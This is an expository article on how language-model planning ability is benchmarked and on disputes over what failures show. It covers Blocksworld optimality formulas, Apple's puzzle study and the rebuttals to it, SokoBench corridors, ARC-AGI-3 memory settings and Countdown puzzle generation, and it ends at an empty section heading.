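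In April 2026, Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*. They arranged the blocks in their Blocksworld problems so that a simple formula gives the length of the shortest plan. The largest problems have nearly 12,000 blocks. They tested Google's own Gemini 3 Pro.

### Four series of problems

Each problem's goal includes only some of the blocks, called targets below. In most problems, the plan has to stack the targets in a given order. All other blocks matter only if they are in the way. The problem file lists its facts in shuffled order, so the model has to work out which blocks form a tower.

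| Series | Problems | Towers | Blocks per tower | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High Towers | 48 | 12 | 8 to 993 | 1 |
| Harvest | 43 | 4 to 207 | 5 to 8 | 1 per tower |
| Grand Challenge | 33 | 6 to 98 | 5 to 59 | 2 to 21 |
| Interleaved Harvest | 50 | 2 or more | 5 to 8 | 2 per tower |

High Towers changes only tower height. Harvest adds towers, but each new tower brings a new target, so the effects of more towers and more targets are hard to separate. Grand Challenge increases height, towers and targets together.

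### A formula for the shortest plan

Let depth(b) be the number of blocks above target b at the start, and let k be the number of targets. If no tower contains more than one target, the shortest plan has length

C = Σ 2 × depth(b) + 2(k − 1),

where the sum runs over all targets. Every block above a target has to move, because otherwise the hand can't lift the target or stack anything on it. Each move takes two actions. The bottom target of the new tower can stay where it is, and the other k − 1 targets each have to move once. No valid plan can use fewer actions, and a plan that puts every obstructing block on the table uses exactly this many.

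The smallest Grand Challenge problem has 50 blocks in six towers, and its goal is to have b3 on b16. These are the two towers that matter, from top to bottom:

```
b37  b14  b15  b46  b50  b26  b34  b3
b2   b49  b21  b16  b31  b30  b38
```

Seven blocks stand above b3 and three above b16, so clearing both takes 2 × (7 + 3) = 20 actions. Picking up b3 and stacking it on b16 takes two more, for a total of 22. The two-stage rule, which first puts every block on the table, would move 44 blocks and need 90 actions.

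The formula is a special case of a result by Gupta and Nau, who show that the shortest plan for any Blocksworld problem with m blocks has m − q + r moves. The number of blocks that can stay where they are is q, and r is the smallest number of extra moves needed to break deadlocks, in which blocks obstruct one another. In the example, 39 blocks can stay and there are no deadlocks, so the plan needs 50 − 39 + 0 = 11 moves, or 22 actions. Only r is hard to compute, but it is always zero in High Towers, Harvest and Grand Challenge because a deadlock requires two targets in the same tower.

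The formula needs a small correction for High Towers, because it always gives an even number and the study's appendix lists only odd lengths for this series, such as 69 and 619. A plan that starts with an empty hand and has an odd number of actions ends with a block in the hand. So the goal was probably to uncover or lift a single block, which changes the length by one.

### Optimal plans of several hundred steps

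The appendix gives the following counts for Gemini 3 Pro and the classical planner LAMA. A plan is optimal if its length matches the formula.

| Series | Gemini, valid | Gemini, optimal | LAMA, valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Towers (48) | 13 | 13 | 2 |
| Harvest (43) | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Grand Challenge (33) | 16 | 16 | 7 |
| Interleaved Harvest (50) | 18 | 5 | 10 |

These success rates depend on how far the researchers extended each series, so the size of the problems Gemini solved is more informative. In Harvest, it found an optimal 766-step plan for a problem with 104 targets. Its longest optimal plans had 619 steps in High Towers and 536 in Grand Challenge.

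In Grand Challenge, Gemini solved all 15 problems with shortest plans of up to 422 steps, but only one of the 18 problems with longer shortest plans. Bohnet and colleagues describe this as a "binary shift from perfect optimality to complete failure".

Many of the invalid plans in High Towers may be almost entirely correct, but a validator rejects even a 665-step plan for one wrong step. Of the 20 invalid plans the appendix lists for this series, ten have exactly the optimal number of steps, and three more are two steps short, as one would expect if the model had skipped a single block. Other plans were far too short, including one with 55 steps for a problem that needs 1,321. Recording the number of valid steps before each plan's first invalid action would distinguish the two kinds of failure.

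The transition was also more gradual in High Towers. Gemini failed at 301 steps, succeeded at 373 and 405, failed at 455 and succeeded at 479. With only one problem at each size, these results can't show precisely where the chance of success falls below one half.

Models can fail long, simple tasks because they make errors in carrying out the steps, even when they have a correct plan. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested execution alone in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each word, told them which words to look up and asked for a running total. Qwen3-32B, answering without intermediate reasoning, was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 steps. With reasoning, GPT-5 could execute over 2,100 steps in one reply, while Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432.

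Sinha and colleagues calculate that a model's success rate falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps if it gets each step right with a constant probability p and never corrects itself. If the success rate reaches one half at 500 steps, p is 99.86%. At that accuracy, Gemini should have solved about six of the 18 longest Grand Challenge problems, but it solved one, so its accuracy per step must have fallen as the problems grew. That is plausible, because each lookup is harder in a longer list of facts. Sinha and colleagues also found that accuracy per step declined during a task, at least in models that answered without reasoning.

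### Two targets in each tower

Interleaved Harvest puts two targets in every tower. The goal tower needs the upper targets from all the towers before any of the lower ones, so the planner has to visit each source tower twice. With N source towers, the shortest plan has length

C = Σ 2 × depth(lower target) + 2N,

where the sum runs over the towers. An upper target has to come off anyway, and it can go straight to its place in the goal tower. The appendix describes the lower targets as coming "first", but the formula is correct only if the upper targets form the bottom of the goal tower. LAMA found plans of exactly this length for the five smallest problems, which supports that reading.

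The study's main text gives Gemini a success rate of about 58% in both Harvest and Interleaved Harvest, with the share of optimal plans falling from 21% in the first to 10% in the second. The appendix matches the optimal-plan figures (9 of 43 and 5 of 50) but contradicts the success rates. It lists 14 and 18 valid plans, which is 33% and 36%, while a 58% rate would require 25 and 29.

They also conflict on plan quality. Bohnet and colleagues write that Gemini follows the optimal length with near-perfect precision until it fails. This is true of all 29 valid plans in High Towers and Grand Challenge. But 5 of the 14 valid plans in Harvest were longer than necessary, one of them by 70%, and so were 13 of 18 in Interleaved Harvest.

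The lengths of these 13 plans suggest what happened. If the towers have 6.5 blocks on average, the two-stage rule takes about 11N actions to put everything on the table and another 4N − 2 to build the goal tower. The next table compares this estimate of 15N − 2 with the lengths of the plans that Gemini and LAMA found.

| Source towers | Shortest plan | Gemini | Two-stage rule, estimated | LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
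| 8 | 84 | 110 | 118 | 84 |
| 20 | 238 | 302 | 298 | 614 |
| 26 | 304 | 404 | 388 | failed |
| 28 | 308 | 308 | 418 | failed |
| 34 | 390 | 510 | 508 | failed |
| 72 | 788 | 788 | 1,078 | failed |

All 13 of Gemini's longer plans are within 11% of the estimate, and its plans did not get further from the optimum as the problems grew. Gemini seems to have switched between an efficient procedure and the familiar two-stage rule. Both procedures produce valid plans, so this would not have been visible from coverage alone.

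### About 47 tokens per step

When Gemini succeeded, it used about 47 reasoning tokens per step of the shortest plan, in both small and large problems. Bohnet and colleagues take this as evidence that it works through the problem one step at a time. The summaries of its reasoning are consistent with this. In the example above, Gemini traced the blocks on top of b3 one by one, did the same for b16, and then wrote out the actions.

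The researchers also consider whether the model forms an internal map of the towers, which would let it find a block without searching the whole list. This might explain how it locates the right fact among thousands in shuffled order. They favour the step-by-step account but can't rule out that a map helps, because they had no access to the model's internal activations.

The roughly constant number of tokens per step is weaker evidence than it seems, because any method that writes out each action a few times will produce it, whether the model tracks every block or just repeats a pattern. Bohnet and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out repetition.

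A token limit may have caused the failures on large problems. Failed attempts often used close to the largest number of tokens observed, and the researchers suggest that the necessary reasoning no longer fit within the limit. But Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Preview* (2025) gives an output limit of 65,536 tokens, enough for almost 1,400 steps at the usual rate. A 500-step problem would need only about 23,500. The limit can explain the failures near 500 steps only if Gemini used far more tokens than usual on them, for example by checking its work repeatedly.

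Some other reasoning models use fewer tokens when problems become too hard for them. In *Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity* (2025), token use by DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini grew roughly linearly with the size of another puzzle, but o3-mini used fewer tokens once the puzzles became very large. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports a similar decline for three models.

### Blocksworld as a graph

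To test whether Gemini depended on knowledge of block stacking, Bohnet and colleagues rewrote the problems in terms of nodes and arrows.

| Blocksworld | Graph version |
|---|---|
| the table | a root node with any number of outgoing arrows |
| the hand | a transfer node with at most one outgoing arrow |
| a rests on b | an arrow from b to a |
| a clear block | a node with no outgoing arrows |
| unstack, then put down | detach a node, then attach it to the root |
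| pick up, then stack | detach a node from the root, then attach it to another node |

In this version, Gemini produced 14 valid plans in High Towers, 13 in Harvest and 14 in Grand Challenge, almost as many as its 13, 14 and 16 in Blocksworld. It failed some easy problems, including the smallest in Grand Challenge, but solved the largest one with an optimal plan of 1,284 steps. In Harvest, only 5 of its 13 valid plans were optimal. At least 7 others were two actions too long, probably because Gemini moved the bottom target to the root before building on it.

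The researchers conclude that memorization doesn't explain the results, and Gemini clearly didn't need the words "block" and "table". But the graph version, like a renamed one, keeps the structure of Blocksworld. The similar scores don't show whether Gemini recognized that structure or worked out the procedure from the rules, which isn't difficult here.

### Why the planners failed so early

LAMA and an optimal planner (A* with an estimate called LM-Cut) each had 60 seconds per problem. A* solved only the smallest High Towers problem. LAMA solved no Grand Challenge problem whose shortest plan exceeded 108 steps. LAMA can find long plans, though. In the study by Corrêa and colleagues, which allowed 30 minutes per task, it found a Blocksworld plan of 1,194 steps.

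The High Towers results suggest that LAMA spent much of the minute preparing to search. It solved a problem with roughly 370 blocks but failed the next one, with roughly 600, although it could have solved that one by taking apart a single tower in 69 steps. LAMA lists every possible action before it searches. Stacking and unstacking each involve two blocks, so 600 blocks give about 720,000 possible actions, most of them irrelevant. *MinePlanner* (2023) reports a similar problem in large Minecraft worlds, where the same planning system ran out of memory on most tasks before it began to search. In Harvest, LAMA already failed at around 190 blocks, so the search itself was probably the obstacle there.

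A different general-purpose planner might have done better. *Lifted Sequential Planning with Lazy Constraint Generation Solvers* (Singh, Ramirez and Lipovetzky, 2023) presents planners that don't list all actions in advance. They clearly outperformed leading optimal planners on problems designed to make such lists unmanageable, although they work best when plans are short.

Gupta and Nau's method for Blocksworld moves blocks straight to their final places whenever it can. It runs in polynomial time and is guaranteed to find a shortest plan if a problem has no deadlocks. It would solve every problem in this study optimally. Conventional programs can therefore handle these problems, and Gemini's lead over LAMA shows that Gemini found an efficient method specific to Blocksworld that LAMA lacks.

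### What the problems leave out

The shortest plan's length is easy to calculate, and the plan itself is easy to find, because each target needs its own set of obstructing blocks removed and clearing one target never makes it harder to clear another. *Learning Features and Abstract Actions for Computing Generalized Plans* (Bonet, Francès and Geffner, 2018) shows that one short rule uncovers a given block in any Blocksworld instance: keep moving the top block above it to the table. *Learning General Policies from Small Examples Without Supervision* (2021) describes a program that learned a three-rule version from small examples, and proves that this version always works. High Towers mainly tests whether a model can apply such a rule hundreds of times without a mistake.

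Harvest and Grand Challenge also require the model to identify the relevant blocks and put the targets in the right order. Interleaved Harvest makes the order matter more, but it still has no deadlocks, because no upper target belongs above a lower one in the goal tower. A model never has to move a block away from its final position or choose which of several conflicting goals to delay. These problems therefore mainly test the local ability of the two that Huang and colleagues distinguish.

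The design is still an improvement on a fixed set of small problems. Researchers can make the problems longer once models can solve the current ones, and they can see whether a model wastes steps even when all its plans are valid. The same formula would work for new models, but the results so far cover only Gemini. The original experiment may be impossible to repeat because Google has shut down the preview version of Gemini 3 Pro.

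A generator could also add deadlocks. If each deadlock is separate from the others, it adds exactly one move, so the shortest length remains easy to calculate. Overlapping deadlocks would test search better, but no simple formula gives the shortest length. Slaney and Thiébaux's program for finding shortest plans could calculate it for up to about 150 blocks.

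## Hard puzzles and disputes over what failure shows

Low scores on hard planning tests often leave the cause of failure unclear. When Gemini 3 Pro failed the largest Blocksworld problems, it may have lost track of the plan, run out of tokens or miscopied a single step. A model fails to plan if it can't find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. But it also scores zero if it makes a mistake writing out the steps of a procedure it knows, misreads the problem, runs out of space for the answer, loses its earlier notes or is given a problem that has no solution.

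### Apple's four puzzles

The best-known dispute of this kind began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They wanted to avoid the contamination of standard mathematics and coding tests, so they chose four puzzles that they could enlarge step by step. A simulator checked every move.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | move N disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^N − 1 |
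| Checker Jumping | swap N red and N blue checkers in a row with one empty space; checkers slide forward or jump over one checker of the other colour | (N + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | take N actors and their N agents across a river in a boat for k people; no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there | depends on N and k; 11 for three pairs and a boat for two |
| Blocks World | merge two stacks of blocks into one tower in a given order, with one spare position | grows roughly in proportion to N |

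The researchers compared two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with counterparts that answer without long reasoning. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Models had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

The paper describes three regimes. On small puzzles, the conventional models did better than the reasoning models for the same amount of computation, but on medium-sized puzzles the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, which varied by puzzle and model, accuracy fell to zero for both. The reasoning models used more tokens as the puzzles grew, but close to the size where accuracy collapsed, they began to use fewer, although they had plenty of tokens left.

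The researchers then put a solution algorithm for Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so the models only had to carry it out. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They concluded that current approaches may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

Within each puzzle, accuracy fell as solutions grew longer, but the number of moves did not predict which puzzles were hard. The models solved more than half of Tower of Hanoi problems needing around 100 moves but consistently failed River Crossing and Checker Jumping problems needing around ten. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), which studies the same four puzzles, argues that three properties limit what a sequence model can learn: the growth of the solution, the number of possible actions, and how local the effects of each move are. The objections to Apple's study also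 apply to only some of the puzzles.

### Tower of Hanoi and the output limit

To move the largest disk in the Tower of Hanoi, a player must first move all the smaller ones to the spare peg, then move them all back on top. Each added disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution for N disks takes L(N) = 2L(N − 1) + 1 = 2^N − 1 moves. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short comment that Claude Opus largely wrote, estimates that a model needs about ten tokens to write down one move.

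| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one full list |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

A 64,000-token limit leaves room for the 12-disk move list but not the 13-disk one. Apple also instructed models in its prompt to include complete move lists in their reasoning, so a model that drafts the list once before answering would already run out of room at 12 disks.

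The objection is therefore correct for the largest puzzles, and the paper's November 2025 revision drops those with more than 12 disks. But most models failed before they reached nine disks, where the full list uses only a small part of the limit. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models chose to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the 15-disk solution. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

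Apple's data on first errors are evidence against early stopping as the main cause of failure, because stopping early would leave the list of moves incomplete rather than produce a wrong move. In Tower of Hanoi, models typically made their first wrong move around move 50 of 255 with eight disks and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten.

Lawsen's programs show that the models knew the procedure, and Apple's experiment with the algorithm in the prompt shows that knowing it wasn't enough. These results are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Both suggest that the models have trouble carrying out a long procedure, but they reveal little about whether a model can find a plan.

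A low, steady error rate per move could also produce what looks like a collapse. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle in 18.2% of attempts, which implies an accuracy of 99.3% per move if its errors were independent. The same accuracy would give a success rate of 43% with seven disks, 3% with nine and 0.1% with ten. The drop looks sudden on a graph that counts disks instead of moves, even though accuracy per move stays the same. The first error would come around move 150 on average, so an error early in a 1,023-move solution doesn't show that the model becomes less accurate on larger puzzles.

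One of Apple's findings is harder to explain this way. Models sometimes went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10. The first 1,023 moves of the shortest 12-disk solution are the same as the 10-disk solution, so a model that follows the algorithm should do equally well at the start of both.

Chance may account for some of this, because models normally choose each token partly at random. The revised paper therefore reports a test of DeepSeek-R1 without this randomness, in which accuracy collapsed at eight disks instead of nine. However, without randomness a model gives nearly the same answer every time, and the study has only one Hanoi puzzle of each size, so the result at eight disks may depend on a single answer.

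*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the output limit more directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled with as few as four. The copies mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to the goal, which looks more like a failure to plan than a slip in writing out a known solution.

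These results rule out the output limit as the only cause. But in the first version, each request gave the model a position without the reasoning that had led to it. The answers were shorter, but the model had to work out again where it was in the solution.

### River Crossing and its impossible instances

Lawsen's objection to River Crossing is right. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, and the original study counted every attempt at such puzzles as a failure. An exhaustive search would have caught the mistake quickly. With six pairs, the 12 people and the boat can each be on one of two banks, so there are at most 2¹³ = 8,192 states to check. The revised paper keeps only puzzles with five pairs or fewer.

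Lawsen adds that models scored zero for correctly recognizing that a puzzle was impossible, but gives no example of such an answer. Models can't be relied on to notice when a problem is impossible, as o1-preview's answers to PlanBench's unsolvable problems showed.

Models also fail on small puzzles that can be solved, so the impossible puzzles don't explain every failure. The puzzle with three pairs can be solved in 11 moves, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first wrong move as early as the fourth. An 11-move answer is far too short for the output limit to matter, and a small error rate per move would rarely make it wrong. The Apple researchers suggest that the web contains few worked examples with more than two pairs, so models may not have seen many in training.

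Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiment using only solvable puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

The 100-pair puzzle is easier because a boat for four allows a simple routine. Two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, repeating until everyone is across. No actor leaves their agent, and N pairs need 2N − 3 crossings, so 100 pairs need 197. A boat for three can't carry two pairs, so some pairs have to split up and the order of crossings matters. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues note that with this boat the puzzle is solvable for at most five pairs, and that few valid solutions remain. Failures with the smaller boat are better evidence that a model searches poorly than success with 100 pairs is that it searches well.

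### Blocks World and Checker Jumping

Apple's original Blocks World prompt asked for the minimum sequence of moves, but the simulator accepted any valid solution. Lawsen argues that a model following the instructions would have wasted effort looking for a shortest plan, which is much harder to find than just any valid one. The objection is fair, and the prompt in the revised paper asks only for a sequence of moves.

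Apple's version also differs from the usual Blocksworld in having three positions for stacks instead of a table with room for every block, so the two-stage rule of putting everything on the table first doesn't work. A solver can instead move the first stack onto the second, block by block, and then move those blocks to the empty position, which restores their original order. It can then build the tower by taking blocks from the two stacks in turn. This takes at most 2N moves for N blocks.

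A puzzle with 30 blocks therefore needs no more than 60 moves, or roughly 600 tokens, so the output limit can't explain why both kinds of model solved none of the puzzles that size. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the models failed to find the routine or lost track of the blocks.

Checker Jumping receives the least attention in the dispute, though it arguably comes closest to testing the ability to look ahead. Checkers can't move backwards, so a move can't be undone, as it always can in the other three puzzles. With two checkers on each side, sliding both red ones forward in succession leaves no legal move.

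None of the published objections applies to Checker Jumping. Its solutions are short, and the puzzle is solvable at every size. Asking for the shortest solution makes no difference, because all solutions are the same length. With N checkers of each color, each red checker has to pass each blue one, which takes N² jumps, and the remaining distance takes 2N slides. The failures on this puzzle are therefore some of the best evidence in the study that the models of early 2025 had trouble with planning itself.

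Earlier failures on hard puzzles are weak evidence of a lasting barrier. GPT-5 has since written a valid 1,729-step plan for a competition task, so models can now produce long answers, at least.

### SokoBench: a corridor with one box

Sokoban seems well suited to exposing planning failures because a careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) deliberately removes this difficulty. Each map is a straight corridor one square wide, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box between them. The player only has to keep walking in the same direction, so the correct answer is one letter repeated the right number of times.

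The corridors are 5 to 100 squares long, in steps of five. With four orientations for each length, there are 80 maps. Three reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B, attempted each map eight times and could write up to 32,768 tokens. An answer counted only if it matched the correct string exactly.

All three models did well on short corridors, got worse once the solution exceeded about 25 moves, and almost always failed on the longest ones. The first version of the paper, from January 2026, calls this "a fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity".

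But the task hardly requires planning, because there are no alternatives to compare and no later consequences to foresee. If a model has noticed that it needs to go right, it only has to count. Monti and colleagues themselves conclude that most errors are counting mistakes. They propose that these mistakes compound along a corridor, as errors per step do in a long plan. A model with a 2.7% chance of miscounting each square would solve half of the 25-square corridors, a quarter of the 50-square ones and 6% of the longest. GPT-5-mini didn't fit this pattern, as it did unusually well at a length of 50, which the researchers suspect is due to memorization.

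In some wrong answers, the player ended up on the goal square, where the box should be. Monti and colleagues take this as a sign that the models don't represent the rules of the game faithfully. A miscount would produce the same result in a corridor, where one extra letter in the answer puts the player on the goal square because this measure of the player's final position ignores obstacles.

The experiment with planning tools is the clearest evidence that planning wasn't the main obstacle. GPT-5-mini, the only model tested that could use the tools reliably, described each map in PDDL, and a classical planner then searched for the solution. Accuracy improved only modestly, even though a planner doesn't make counting errors. Only seven of the 320 runs produced a syntax error. In most failures, the planner correctly solved the problem it was given, but GPT-5-mini had described a corridor of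 the wrong length.

The model also did worse on vertical corridors than on horizontal ones. Both need equally long plans, but a vertical corridor spans many lines of text, so the difference must come from reading the map rather than planning the route.

Monti and colleagues also revised their interpretation. In their first abstract, they attributed the tools' modest benefit to "inherent architectural limitations", whereas the one published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* refers to counting characters and tracking a simple state over many steps. They also describe the corridors as mainly a sanity check and plan to add obstacles and dead ends.

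Token use in SokoBench kept rising with corridor length, in contrast to the fall in reasoning effort that Apple reported. Each extra square added 30 to 51 tokens to correct answers and 55 to 86 to wrong ones. On long corridors, models often repeated the same step until they reached the token limit. Falling effort is therefore not a dependable sign that a model has met a problem beyond its ability.

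A simple control would give the same corridors as coordinates, with the player at square 1, the box at square 12 and the goal at square 40. If accuracy recovered, reading the map would be the obstacle. Researchers could also ask only for the corridor's length. A model that gets the length right but still writes the wrong number of moves has trouble writing out the plan.

### Two settings on ARC-AGI-3

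ARC Prize, a nonprofit that develops tests of general intelligence, runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of games without instructions. Players have to find out what their actions do and what the goal is, so planning is only one of several abilities the benchmark tests. The score measures how efficiently a model uses its actions compared with people.

Models did very badly on ARC-AGI-3 at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The organizers examined 160 replays and reasoning traces to find out where the models went wrong.

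OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) offers another explanation for such low scores. GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8%. When OpenAI's researchers read some of its attempts, the model at first seemed not very bright to them too. Then they noticed two features of the official harness, the program that connects the model to the game.

The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarizes a long history. With these changes, the score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.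 OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

The fair comparison is between 13.3% and 38.3%, because both figures come from the public games. Official scores come from a semi-private set, which ARC Prize doesn't publish but has to send to the developers' servers for testing. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. If the 30.2% is an official score, the two models played different games under different conditions, so the comparison doesn't show which is better. OpenAI doesn't give separate scores for the two settings, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

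ARC Prize defended the official setup, arguing that using no provider-specific settings makes comparisons fair. The Decoder reports that its co-founder François Chollet then ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge about it. He accepts general settings available to every user, even if they differ between companies, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

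OpenAI stood to benefit from a higher score, but ARC Prize later found a large effect in its own tests. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) gives results for the semi-private games at different levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | With the provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
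| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The games are then far from saturated, and its score depends heavily on reasoning effort, though not in a regular way, since it scores higher with no reasoning than with low effort. With the memory features, all its scores on the same games are close to the maximum.

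ARC Prize now reports both kinds of results separately. In its view, one measures how models compare under identical minimal conditions, and the other measures how well each model performs with the features its developer designed for it. The organizers still believe that a future artificial general intelligence should succeed in the standard setup.

The standard setup tests how well a model keeps notes, which is a useful ability, but a low score doesn't show that the model can't learn the rules or plan. The setup with memory features is a closer match to the human baseline, because the people tested didn't forget their reasoning after every move.

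### Checks for a hard test

Researchers can check small puzzles for solvability by exhaustive search. For larger ones, they can build each puzzle backwards from a solved position or rely on a proof, such as the known limits for River Crossing. Impossible problems can be useful too, but only if the researchers label them and the prompt, unlike PlanBench's, lets the model answer that no plan exists.

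Researchers can check whether a full list of moves fits within the token limit by multiplying the number of moves in the shortest solution by the tokens per move and leaving room for at least one draft. With a limit of 64,000 tokens and ten tokens per move, this allows up to 11 disks in Tower of Hanoi. For larger puzzles, they could ask for a program instead, which tests whether the model knows a procedure but not whether it can carry one out.

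Another option is to ask for a short answer that depends on a long chain of reasoning. The *LongCoT* benchmark does this with 2,500 problems in fields such as mathematics, chemistry and chess. The problems take tens to hundreds of thousands of reasoning tokens, but the final answers are easy to check. The drawback is that a wrong answer doesn't show where the reasoning failed, whereas a validator can find the first bad move in a full move list. The reasoning also has to fit within the model's token limit.

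The published setup should state the prompt, token limit, reasoning effort, tools, and what the model can still see of its earlier work. In interactive tests, access to earlier work can matter more than the choice of model. GPT-6 Astra scored 34 points higher with its memory features on and no reasoning effort than it did at maximum effort in the standard setup.

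## Countdown: a number game designed against memorization

In Countdown, the player combines given numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. The game comes from a British television show that began in 1982, according to *(The Final) Countdown* (Alliot, 2015). Tower of Hanoi becomes harder for language models largely because its solutions get longer, but Countdown puzzles can be hard even though their solutions are short. Even with ten numbers, a solution takes only nine steps. A model may still run out of room while searching for a solution, but it will always have enough room to write one.

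In *Seemingly Simple Planning Problems are Computationally Challenging*, Katz, Kokel and Sreedharan (2025) propose Countdown as a test of planning. They object that travel-planning tests are hard to formalize and check, and that competition domains target the weaknesses of classical planners. The table lists their criteria for a better benchmark and how well Countdown meets them.

| Desired property | Countdown |
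|---|---|
| A short description in ordinary language | The rules take a few sentences |
| Exact rules | Each instance fully defines its states, actions and their results |
| Checkable answers | A program only has to redo the arithmetic |
| Computational difficulty | The general problem is NP-complete, but this says little about small instances |
| Too many instances to memorize | True for a wide range of numbers, but not for the best-known versions of the game |
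| New instances on demand | A generator produces them at any chosen size |

### A small puzzle and its dead ends

A state in Countdown is the collection of numbers still available. An action replaces two of them with the result of one operation. In the version that Katz and colleagues use, the player must use every number, so the goal is to end with a single number equal to the target. The 24 Game is the special case with four numbers and the target 24. Here is a solution for 3, 4, 5 and 6.

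| Step | Action | Numbers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 + 5 = 8 | 4, 6, 8 |
| 2 | 8 − 4 = 4 | 4, 6 |
| 3 | 4 × 6 = 24 | 24 |

Starting with 4 × 6 = 24 fails, though it looks better, because it leaves 3, 5 and 24, and no combination of all three gives 24. Countdown has no action that undoes a step, so a careless first step can make the goal unreachable, as in Sokoban.

Countdown uses so few numbers that a program can check whether the target is still reachable from every state. *ChainSearch* (Nwadike, Zuhri et al., 2026) labels every step of a small model's reasoning this way. The labels identify the first legal action that makes the target unreachable.

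Countdown needs the numeric extension of PDDL. Addition, for example, could look like this:

```
(:action add            ; replace two numbers by their sum
  :parameters (?a ?b)
  :precondition (and (available ?a) (available ?b)
                     (not (= ?a ?b)))
  :effect (and (increase (value ?a) (value ?b))
               (not (available ?b))
               (decrease (numbers-left) 1)))
```

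With k numbers left, the player can choose from k(k − 1)/2 pairs. Each pair allows one sum, one product, two differences and two quotients, since order matters in subtraction and division. That makes at most 6 × k(k − 1)/2 = 3k(k − 1) actions. Multiplying these limits from k = n down to k = 2 gives at most 3ⁿ⁻¹ × n! × (n − 1)! complete sequences for n numbers.

| Numbers | First actions, at most | Complete sequences, at most |
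|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 3,888 |
| 5 | 60 | 233,280 |
| 6 | 90 | 21 million |
| 7 | 126 | 2.6 billion |
| 10 | 270 | 26 quadrillion |

Many sequences lead to the same states, so a good program doesn't have to try every sequence counted in the table. But the growth still matters for a reasoning model. Writing out an exhaustive search with four numbers takes at most 36 + 648 + 3,888 = 4,572 steps. At ten tokens per step, that is about 46,000 tokens, which would fit within the 64,000-token limit in Apple's puzzle study. Five numbers would need about 2.7 million tokens, so a model has to rule out most possibilities without trying them.

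### Choosing a rare target

Katz and colleagues propose a generator that starts with the numbers and then picks the target. It follows many random sequences of actions until one number is left, counts how often each result occurs, and makes the rarest one the target. If 10,000 random sequences from 3, 4, 5 and 6 ended at 18 eighty times and at 31 twenty times, the generator would choose 31 over 18.

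Every puzzle made this way has a solution, because at least one sequence has reached the target. This avoids the mistake in Apple's River Crossing test. A target that random play seldom reaches should also have few solutions, so a lucky guess is less likely to succeed.

The method becomes less reliable as puzzles grow. With 20 numbers, there can be more than 10⁴⁴ sequences, and any practical sample covers almost none of them, so a target that appears only once in the sample may still have an enormous number of solutions.

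Katz and colleagues compare their puzzles with those from two earlier generators, neither of which picks targets for their rarity. The first is from Stream of Search, a 2024 project that trained language models on written-out searches. The second is from Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated tasks for reinforcement learning introduced in *REASONING GYM* (2025). *Frontier Learning* (2026) explains that Reasoning Gym makes its Countdown puzzles harder by using more numbers, larger numbers and a different range of targets. When Katz and colleagues ran two conventional search programs on puzzles from all three generators, difficulty rose and fell at about the same puzzle sizes. For such programs, choosing a rare target therefore seems to matter less than the number of inputs.

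### New puzzles and the public 24 Game

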